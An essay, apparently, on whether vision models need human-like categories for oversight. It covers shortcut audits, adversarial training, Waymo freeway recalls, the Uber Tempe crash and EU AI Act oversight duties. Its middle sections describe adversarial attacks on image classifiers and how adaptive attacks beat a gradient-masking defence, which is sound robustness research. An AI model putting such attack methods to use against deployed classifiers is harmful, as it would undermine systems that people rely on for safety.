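Gichoya and colleagues instead recommend recording patients' race and checking each model's performance by race, sex and age. Suppose a classifier is right for 92% of one group and 80% of another, and the second group makes up a sixth of patients. Its overall accuracy of 90% hides the gap, but separate figures reveal it even if nobody knows which cue the model uses. Developers can then change the model to make its results more equal and measure again. This is a strong argument that oversight does not require a name for every cue.

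An auditor needs a name for a group of patients to check how well a classifier works on them. If the classifier fails on patients whose X-rays share some unrecorded property, nobody will know to compare those patients with the rest.

Testing at a new hospital avoids that problem but can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at both familiar and new hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both, a network could use sex to improve its score without detecting any disease. Testing would reveal the shortcut only at a hospital where the link between sex and COVID-19 was different.

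### An audit with planted cues

An extension of Adebayo and colleagues' method could settle much of this. Researchers would plant two cues in each of several sets of training images, choosing from visible marks with ordinary names, visible patterns without names, and patterns too faint to see. Other models would train on images without planted cues, to check for false alarms. Teams of auditors who didn't know the cues would then try to find and fix the problems. One team would have heat maps, another would have sparse autoencoder features that it could name as it liked, and a third would have only the models' answers on test images it chose to collect.

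The researchers would score the repaired models on images in which each planted cue pointed to the wrong label. If the third team succeeded on unnamed cues, that would show that behavioural tests are enough for repair. If only the team with features succeeded, looking inside the network would be worth the effort, and the researchers could test the names that team invented by asking new auditors to apply them. A repair that reduced reliance on one planted cue but increased reliance on the other would be direct evidence that the model had moved to a different shortcut.

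## Whether training can bring model categories closer to human ones

Removing shortcuts one at a time is slow, and a repaired model may switch to another shortcut. Developers can instead try to change how a model groups images in general. They have trained models on images altered to fool them, changed images before they reach the model, and trained models on people's judgements of which things are alike.

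### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds a search to each step of ordinary training:

1. For each image in a batch, a program looks for the small change that most increases the loss. It nudges every pixel in the harmful direction several times, and trims the total change whenever it exceeds the limit *ε*.
2. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the changed images, keeping their original labels.

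In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all training images, of

max L(*x* + *δ*, *y*), for changes *δ* no larger than *ε*

where L is the loss and *y* is the correct label. A cue that such a change can reverse no longer helps, so the network has to rely on cues that survive the attack. The method takes much more computing than ordinary training and usually costs some accuracy on unaltered photographs.

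Several findings suggest that the surviving cues are ones people use. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks designed with robust networks can also fool people. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that further training on attacked images made CLIP and a family of networks called DINO 3 to 7% better at matching people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

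Brain scans also provide indirect evidence. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, used networks to predict activity in the brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Ordinary networks predicted it about equally well, but image changes too faint to see could push their predictions to extremes. Robust networks gave steadier predictions, and the changes that affected them looked more meaningful. This counts in favour of robust networks only if a real brain would also ignore the faint changes, which the researchers assumed and didn't test.

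### Pictures made to split robust classifiers

Robust networks could share some human cues and still place category boundaries differently from humans. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this with controversial stimuli, which are pictures that two models confidently assign to different categories. They searched for such pictures using pairs drawn from four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers.

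Suppose the search wants one classifier to answer "lion" and the other "race car". An image generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, and the search adjusts those numbers to minimise

−ln(first classifier's confidence in "lion") − ln(second classifier's confidence in "race car")

If both confidences are 0.9, the total is about 0.2. If the first is 0.99 and the second 0.01, it is about 4.6, so the search can't succeed by making only one classifier confident. Earlier searches of this kind adjusted pixels directly, and when both classifiers were robust, the results often didn't look like anything recognizable. This search used a generator that had learned from photographs, so its pictures contained object-like shapes.

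The researchers had 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of the six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of labels. Ten of the 60 participants judged each picture, choosing between the two labels and rating their confidence.

| | Classifiers' agreement with people | People's agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Four classifiers, each on pictures made to split it from another | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
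| The same, counting only choices that people were certain of | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all the pictures | 67.3% | 81.3% |

In the first two rows, the human figure is how often the majority of the other nine people predicted a person's choice. In the last row, it is how often two individuals agreed.

The comparison in the first row is deliberately severe. The two classifiers give opposite answers to each picture, so exactly one of them matches any given person. The four scores must therefore average about 50%, however human-like the classifiers are. A single classifier could still have scored well above that. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9%, but no classifier came close to this with real people.

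The agreement among people is more revealing than the 50%. If the pictures had been ambiguous, people would have disagreed too. Since they mostly agreed, one classifier in each pair usually chose a label that most people rejected. The search could find such pictures for every pair of classifiers and every pair of labels, but this doesn't show how often similar pictures appear in ordinary use. No one can run the same search on two people, who might also have blind spots of their own.

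The 17 other classifiers give a fairer comparison because they played no part in making or choosing the pictures. It is also fairer to compare them with individuals than with a majority, which smooths out personal quirks. They still fell 14 points short of individuals, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 16. They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, and the more robust ones were no closer to people. The gap might be smaller on ordinary photographs, since pictures that four robust classifiers disagreed on may be unusually hard for others trained in a similar way.

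Reznik and colleagues explain the gap by noting that adversarial training fixes the network's answers only within a small distance of the training photographs, and these pictures lie well outside it. This explanation fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that even the most robust network they measured had categories with far more dimensions than photographs of the same things have.

### Changes that a robust network ignores

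A classifier can also differ from people by ignoring changes that matter to them. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for such changes by starting with a picture that strongly activated one of a network's outputs, such as "cup", and looking for pictures as different from it as possible that still strongly activated that output. They measured the difference in the pixels, in a middle layer or in a deep layer. Maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. In the middle layer it changed texture and colour, and in the deep layer it changed the object's pose or the number of objects.

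Twenty-five people then tried to name the resulting pictures, choosing from 12 labels. They recognised more of the robust network's pictures than the ordinary network's at every layer tested. The gap narrowed at deeper layers, because the robust network's pictures became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. This suggests that adversarial training does more to align how a network handles brightness and contrast than how it handles pose.

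The result may depend on the kind of attack used in training. The network that people judged had been trained to resist changes of limited total size. For a network trained against changes of limited size per pixel, as Reznik and colleagues' classifiers were, the pictures stayed recognisable to other networks at every depth, but that test doesn't show whether people would recognise them. *MAME* describes nearly the opposite pattern from a different kind of search, with people and models agreeing on high-level features but differing in low-level processing. Tausani and colleagues pushed pictures as far from the original as the network would tolerate, whereas most earlier work looked for pictures that the network treats as nearly identical to the original. The patterns may differ simply because the two methods explore different parts of a category.

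### Several resolutions at once

A person's eyes are always moving, so the brain receives a stream of slightly different views, some sharp and some blurred, whereas a standard classifier gets one sharp, still image. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to narrow this difference by giving a network four versions of each CIFAR image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

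As a second defence, they trained a small classifier on each of many layers and combined the results so that no single layer determined the answer. They did this because when an attack makes a network's final layer classify a dog as a car, the activity in earlier layers often still indicates a dog. Without adversarial training, the system reached about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Attacks on it also tended to produce recognisable features of the target object, which the researchers took as a sign that its categories had become more human.

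Most of this robustness disappeared when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained their own copies of the model with the published code and attacked 100 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
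| Standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Attacks adapted to this defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The standard attacks had failed because of gradient masking, where a defence hides how an attacker should change the input but doesn't remove the weakness. Here the random noise and the unusual way of combining layers both hid this. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many random runs and designed their attacks on a copy of the system that combined the layers by a simple average. Those attacks then worked on the real system.

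The first version of their evaluation, which reported accuracy near zero, had its own mistake. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the program measured each round of changes from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so a pixel could have moved by 160 levels after 20 rounds. The table gives the corrected figures.

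Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, and argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures. At a lecture, most of the audience classified an attacked picture of a house as a road, as the model had. This was one of two pictures, and the audience chose from a short list of labels. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their attacks added recognisable features. Attacks that add such features are therefore poor evidence that a model is robust. Among defences supported by testing rather than a mathematical guarantee, Zhang and colleagues consider adversarial training the only kind that has lasted.

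### A newborn's eyesight, and a little blur

Newborns have blurry vision, with little contrast or colour. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on images that began this way and gradually sharpened, following measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. In one version, each pass through the training images represented two months of life.

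In tests using pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape among those that follow either cue. It is about 0.96 for adults. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.34 and was 63% accurate on normal photographs. One developmental version scored 0.70 with 65% accuracy, and another scored 0.83 but lost about four percentage points of accuracy. Contrast mattered most. In a smaller experiment, training with only the contrast changes gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for only the blur. Presenting the stages in random order weakened the effect.

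Shape bias is a narrow measure, as Burgert and colleagues' criticism of the pictures used to measure it suggests. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested whether networks could identify abstract shapes hidden in scenes. Their best network identified 36% of them, compared with 9% for the ordinary network and 21% for the best vision-language model they tried. This is a large improvement, but people identify such shapes easily.

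Under the strongest attack of one standard type, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. Attacks tailored to the finished network might lower that figure, even though the network has no random steps like those that made the first tests of the multi-resolution defence misleading. Adversarially trained networks did well against this type of attack but worse than the developmental networks on random noise.

Wolff and colleagues made a large CLIP model's errors more like human errors, without further training, by blurring the test images before the model processed them.

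| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP with blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Part of the gain in error consistency probably comes from lowering the model's accuracy to the human level. This raises the highest possible kappa by about a fifth, from 0.84 to 1, by a rough calculation from the overall accuracies. The measured kappa rose by about a third, so the errors themselves also seem to have become more like human ones.

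The people in these experiments saw each image for only a fifth of a second, and in that time the visual system passes on little fine detail. The best amount of blur roughly matched that loss. This supports Firestone's advice to give machines human limits before concluding that their categories differ. The same blur may be less suitable for an overseer who has more time, because people take in more detail when they look for longer.

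The result also weakens a suggestion by Reznik and colleagues that classifiers built from image generators might have categories closer to human ones. One such classifier, based on Google's Imagen, had the highest published error consistency, at 0.31. But Imagen shrinks its input to 64 pixels across, and CLIP reached 0.35 when Wolff and colleagues shrank its images in the same way.

### Training on people's judgements of similarity

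None of these methods gives a network information about which things people consider alike. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that networks group similar things, such as breeds of dog, better than they capture broad relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One classifier placed lizards near plants and fruit that shared their colour, texture or background.

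People had already given 4.7 million answers to odd-one-out questions about photographs of 1,854 objects. That is too few objects to retrain a large network on directly, so the researchers used a "teacher":

1. They adjusted the output of the CLIP-like model SigLIP to predict people's answers and how divided people would be. Its accuracy rose from 44% to 62%, near the 67% that disagreement among people allows.
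2. The teacher sorted ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. The researchers drew ten million sets of three, usually with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each set, the teacher gave the probability that each pair was the most alike. For a lizard, a dog and a fern, a probability of 67% for lizard and dog makes the fern the odd one out with the same probability.
4. They trained other networks to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

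The researchers then asked 473 new people to pick the odd one out at three levels of difficulty. The table shows how often each network matched the majority choice. Guessing would match it 33% of the time.

| Three pictures from | Networks before | Networks after | One person against the others' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| The same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
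| Two categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A network can exceed the human figure because each person has quirks that the majority lacks. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broadest comparisons, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. This could help an overseer, because a network that is uncertain where people hesitate gives warnings that people can understand.

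The retrained networks also did better at ordinary tasks. Given one labelled example per class, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the test images showed different subtypes from the training images, such as other breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify and people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points.

Unlike blurring, this method improved both accuracy and agreement with people. But Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because people's judgements contain mistakes and vary with context and culture.

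### Average agreement and rare errors

Training can raise a model's agreement with people without reducing its bizarre errors, which are the ones an overseer is least likely to foresee. Suppose a model disagrees with people on 3% of images, and one in thirty of those disagreements is bizarre, such as labelling a pedestrian a mailbox. Training then cuts the disagreements to 1%, but removes only understandable ones, such as confusing two breeds of terrier. Agreement rises from 97% to 99%, but the model still makes 1,000 bizarre errors per million images, as it did before training.

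Fort and Lakshminarayanan draw the same distinction between agreement in most cases, which ordinary tests measure, and agreement in all cases, which testers have to check by looking for exceptions. Their own defence illustrates this, since most of its apparent robustness disappeared when attackers searched harder.

A model's average agreement with humans also seems to be a poor guide to its worst-case performance. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 models on 106 tests of their similarity to human and animal vision and their performance on difficult images. Average similarity to human behaviour explained only 7% of the differences in accuracy under a very weak attack, and had no clear relationship with accuracy under stronger ones. Some individual tests, especially those of shape bias, were more strongly related to accuracy under attack. These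 are correlations across very different models, so they can't show what would happen if developers made a particular model more human-like.

ImageNet-A comes closest to measuring strange errors directly. The largest gain on it was 9.5 percentage points, a 1.6-fold improvement, which implies that accuracy rose from about 16% to 25%. Training on human similarity judgements therefore removes some errors that people would avoid, but the improved model still got about three-quarters of the photographs wrong. Because the photographs were chosen for being hard for models, this result can't be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

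To find that rate, researchers could run the same model before and after each kind of training on an unselected set of images from one real use. People who didn't know which version had made an error would judge whether a person might have made it too. The set would have to be very large because bizarre errors are rare. Even if a model made no such errors, researchers would need about 300,000 images to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

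The researchers should also run a new search for controversial stimuli against each retrained model, because images designed to make other models disagree can fail to expose its particular weaknesses. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, the four classifiers agreed with people 65 to 72% of the time on images designed to make other classifiers disagree. If bizarre errors became rarer in ordinary use and the new searches mostly failed, the training would have changed the model's categories in the way overseers need. If the errors became rarer but the searches still succeeded easily, the model would be safer with ordinary images, but people could still fool it deliberately.

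## Whether measured reliability is enough to trust a vision system

No training method yet gives a vision model fully human categories, so users have to rely largely on the model's past performance. That record is better evidence of future reliability the more images it covers and the more closely new images resemble them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a classifier has labelled 300 images without a mistake. Its true error rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. If the rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

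(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model makes no errors on *n* test images, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/*n*. For 300 images the bound is 1%, and a model with a higher error rate would classify all 300 correctly less than one time in twenty. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up.

Showing that a system rarely causes serious harm can take a very long record, as Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, calculated for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

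One death during testing would replace the 3 in the formula with about 4.7 and raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Common harms are much easier to study. If human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, a car can be shown to do no worse by driving less than a million miles without one.

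The bound assumes that future conditions will resemble the tested ones. If one mile in 10,000 runs through a road closure, 271 million miles include only about 27,000 miles of closures. Even a perfect record on those miles would show only that the car fails at closures less than once every 9,000 miles. A car could be far worse than people at closures without much effect on its overall record.

It also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when every car runs the same software. Suppose ten cars pass each of 300 closures without a mistake. Treating these as 3,000 separate trials gives a bound of 0.1%. But if the cars always succeed or fail together at a given closure, there were really only 300 trials, and the bound is 1%. For cases in between, a common approximation divides the number of trials by

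1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of cars per closure and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten cars and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 passes are worth about 545, and the bound is 0.55%.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the longest record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of people driving the same distance in the same areas. The table gives the main results, and the totals in its first two rows are calculated from the published differences.

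| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Any injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Any injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

With 183 crashes, chance could move Waymo's injury rate by about 15% in either direction, which is far too little to explain the gap. The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo raised the human injury figures because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The comparison of airbag-deployment crashes used no such correction and also showed 82% fewer.

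Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. They decided for themselves which reported crashes were serious enough for a police report, and counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles.

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only to a record with no deaths, so it can't be compared directly with Waymo's 271 million. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison.

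Two other limits mattered more in 2026. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. The analysis also pools miles from many software versions, although passengers ride with only the latest one.

### Into the closed lanes

Waymo had trouble with freeway construction zones all year. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the early cases. On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed its operations and then returned the cars to freeways. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo took its cars off freeways again, updated the software on all 3,871 affected vehicles in June, and resumed freeway driving that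 summer.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo released another update on 6 November to keep cars away from closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

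California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Another car had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. A new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a fix.

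Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents that led to the ban and the new recall involved a collision or an injury, so they add nothing to a count of injury crashes. The favourable analysis and the ban are both reasonable, because the analysis measures harm on city streets, while the ban responds to a danger on freeways that had not yet hurt anyone. Someone who trusted the cars on freeways because of their city record was relying on a measurement that didn't cover freeways.

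Before its cars can return, Waymo must give the regulator evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The regulator is asking for measured reliability in the conditions where the cars had failed. It doesn't require Waymo to show that the cars recognise a closure by the same cues as a person.

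### Which failures a person would have foreseen

The recall filings describe the failures in enough detail to ask whether unfamiliar perceptual categories caused them. The last column is a judgement about someone who knew how people drive but had no record of the cars' earlier mistakes.

| What the car did | Where the fault lay, on Waymo's account | Would a person have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
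| Drove past ramp-closure signs | It did not recognise the closure | No, because people find the signs easy to read |
| Drove between cones into a closed lane | It gave priority to avoiding another hazard, did not recognise the zone, or both | Not in this form, though people know that roadworks are confusing |
| Stopped for a school bus, then set off too early | It judged that it was blocking the bus | No, because a driver who has stopped has usually understood the situation |
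| Slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop | It responded too weakly to water it had detected | Probably, since drivers misjudge floodwater too |

Only the ramp closures are a clear case of a car failing to see what a person would. In the flooding recall, documented in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected a lane that might be impassable. Human categories would not have prevented that failure, because it began after the car had recognised what was in front of it.

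Waymo's school bus recall shows how a software update can make a past reliability record misleading. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and for a long time this caused no trouble. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that a release in autumn 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as obstructing it and drove past its flashing red lights. No number of earlier miles could have revealed this fault, because it appeared only with the new release.

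The fleet shared these failures. Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles in each recall had the defect, and seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May. The 13 incidents in the spring fell on three dates, so for estimating a failure rate they are closer to three observations than to 13.

Sharing lets one correction reach every car. Waymo installed its school-bus fix across 3,067 vehicles in less than two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. But a shared fix can also be wrong in every car at once. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the school-bus update had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

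The later violations may have had different causes. People can describe the error accurately ("the car passes school buses") without knowing which part of the software produces it, as with the farmer's cows on the beach.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

A fatal crash in 2018 gives the strongest evidence that categories themselves can matter. A test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019.

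The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which was enough time to stop. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as "other". It switched between those two labels several times, then changed to "bicycle", back to "other", and to "bicycle" again, without ever classifying her as a pedestrian.

The label mattered because the software used it to predict where an object would go. For example, it might assign a vehicle in the next lane a path along that lane, and treat an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg's label kept changing, so the software repeatedly failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. By the time it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car could no longer avoid her. The software then held back any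 braking for another second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent false alarms.

A person might also have been unsure whether the distant shape crossing the road was a cyclist or a pedestrian, but would still have seen one thing moving steadily from left to right. The software's uncertainty about the category made it lose track of the object's movement, which few people would have expected from their own experience of seeing.

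The case supports human-like categories less than it first seems to. If the software had kept one record of her movement even as its label for her changed, it would have predicted her path fairly well, even with labels that no person would use. Measurement could also have exposed the fault. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so a single test with a pedestrian in the middle of the road might have revealed the problem, while millions of miles without such a pedestrian would not have.

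The software was only one cause of the crash. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road, as the job required. It also criticised Uber's safety management and its supervision of operators.

One of Waymo's November recalls followed a crash that faintly resembled this one. Claims Journal reports that a car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection before something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would normally assume the officer was still there. The public account leaves other explanations open, but it would be worth testing whether such systems keep track of people they can no longer see.

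### What the law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems even if they have a good record. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If a system identifies people from their faces or other physical traits, the user generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

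Two people can check a match between faces because faces are a human category, but nobody could check the cue that lets a network identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Still, Article 14 does not require overseers to share a system's categories. A radiologist who knows a classifier's error rate on each type of scanner understands one of its limitations without knowing what cue it uses. The requirement to notice unexpected performance is harder to meet, because an overseer first needs an idea of what to expect.

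Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers measured reliability, requiring an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, and protection against attacks such as adversarial examples. The Act also requires that people be able to intervene when a system's measured reliability turns out to be a poor guide to its behavior.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Cars are mostly outside Article 14 because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle rules.

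Those vehicle rules often use a careful human driver as the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways, comes with guidance that includes a numerical model of such a driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, in which time a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels about 19 metres. The automated car should avoid any such collision that the model driver would have avoided.

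The careful-driver standard is higher than the one in Waymo's analysis, which compares its cars with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. When Waymo tests collision avoidance before release, it uses a model closer to the careful driver: an unimpaired person whose eyes are on the danger. The careful-driver standard also applies to one situation at a time, so a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers can still fall short of it at a row of cones.

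But the standard concerns only what the car does. A car that recognised closures by a cue people can't see would still meet the standard as long as it stayed out of the closed areas.

### When human-like errors add to a measured rate

If two systems have the same measured error rate, the one with more human-like errors could still deserve more trust in some situations.

The most obvious limit of measured reliability is that it may not carry over to new conditions. The cities in Waymo's analysis have no appreciable snowfall, so its record provides almost no evidence about driving in a blizzard. If a car failed roughly as people do, a planner could start from what is known about human drivers in snow, such as how often they lose sight of the lane markings. But the evidence for that likeness also comes from tests, and the likeness may not extend to conditions that nobody has tested. For example,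 the convolutional networks that Xu and colleagues tested lost their likeness to people on heavily blurred pictures.

A deliberate attack makes the measured error rate nearly irrelevant. The 3/*n* bound applies to images drawn at random from ordinary use, but an attacker searches for images that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier with no errors in a million photographs could still fail on almost every photograph altered to fool it. If attacks worked only when they also fooled people, an attacker would have to make visible changes, but Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest that a human reviewer would then approve some of the wrong answers.

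A person should also be better able to take control if the system has trouble where they expect it to. Uber's operator had no reason to think a straight, dry road would be difficult for the car, and its alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

A system that asks for help at the right moment can still get the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car had been right to stop and its question used ordinary human categories, but the person answered it incorrectly.

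Five human drivers passed the same bus, so a human-like error isn't necessarily safe. Waymo would expect human drivers to have 404 injury crashes at intersections, and those also result from human errors. A car that copied those errors would be easier to anticipate but much more dangerous.

Human-like errors add little when conditions are stable and failures are common enough to count. A hospital that uses one classifier on scans from the same machines can measure the classifier's error rate directly by regularly checking a random sample of its answers. Knowing that the errors looked familiar would not improve accuracy. The hospital should repeat the check whenever the software, the scanners or the patients change.

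Waymo's freeway problems came more from having too few relevant measurements than from trusting measurement. On this evidence, human-like categories are mainly useful for deciding what to test next, and they can't replace a test in the new conditions. Durán and Formanek's requirement that people give reasons for trusting a method supports the same conclusion, since a record from city streets is a weak reason to trust a car among freeway cones.

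### What would settle it

Waymo has not published how many closures its cars encountered, so outsiders can't tell how bad the closure problem was. The filings and press reports describe at least 24 incidents in 2026. The cars failed at about one closure in 40 if they met 1,000 of them, but only about one in 4,000 if they met 100,000. Companies could report how many closures, stopped school buses and officers directing traffic their cars encountered, along with the failures, the number of separate sites and the software version. Regulators would need the same figures for human drivers, who sometimes enter closed lanes too.

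An experiment could test whether human-like errors help people predict a system's failures beyond what its measured reliability already shows. Researchers would take several driving systems with the same error rate in ordinary simulated traffic but different error consistency with people, and leave their software unchanged. They would choose 20 conditions that none of the systems had met, such as snow, hidden police officers and altered signs. Before any tests, experienced overseers would forecast how often each system would fail in each condition. A statistical model would make the same forecasts using only the systems' records in ordinary simulated traffic.

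Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 scenes takes 3,000 independent scenes without a failure, or 60,000 to show it for each of the 20 conditions. Running that many is practical in simulation, though researchers would have to repeat a sample of the scenes on a test track to check that the simulator was realistic.

If the more human-like systems failed less in the new conditions, or if overseers forecast their failures better than the statistical model did, regulators would have reason to ask for human-like errors as well as a low error rate. If neither happened, regulators would do better to test more conditions and require a new test with every release.

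## Whether different mistakes make human-AI teams more accurate

A classifier that does well in tests can still make mistakes, so hospitals and other institutions often have a person work alongside it to catch them. The team can be more accurate than either member alone only if the two make mistakes on different images and the team can tell whose answer to use.

### Where a team can gain

Suppose a person and an AI each label 90% of images correctly. The table shows how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs if their errors are unrelated and, in brackets, if they err on exactly the same images.

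| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 81% (90%) | 9% (0%) |
| Person wrong | 9% (0%) | 1% (10%) |

Suppose a person and an AI each classify 90% of images correctly, and their team chooses between their answers. Teaming up can improve accuracy only on images that exactly one of them gets right. If their errors are unrelated, these make up 18% of the total, and a team that picked the right answer whenever there was one would be 99% accurate. If they get the same images wrong, the team stays at 90%.

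Real errors usually overlap in part. For error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between the errors,

share that both get wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

If a human and an AI each have an error rate of 10%, the chance that both are wrong is 1% + 9% × *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. For equally accurate observers, *ρ* equals their error consistency. The team's accuracy also depends on how often it picks the right member when only one is right.

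| Error correlation | Exactly one right | Team picks the right one 55% of the time | 70% of the time | Always |
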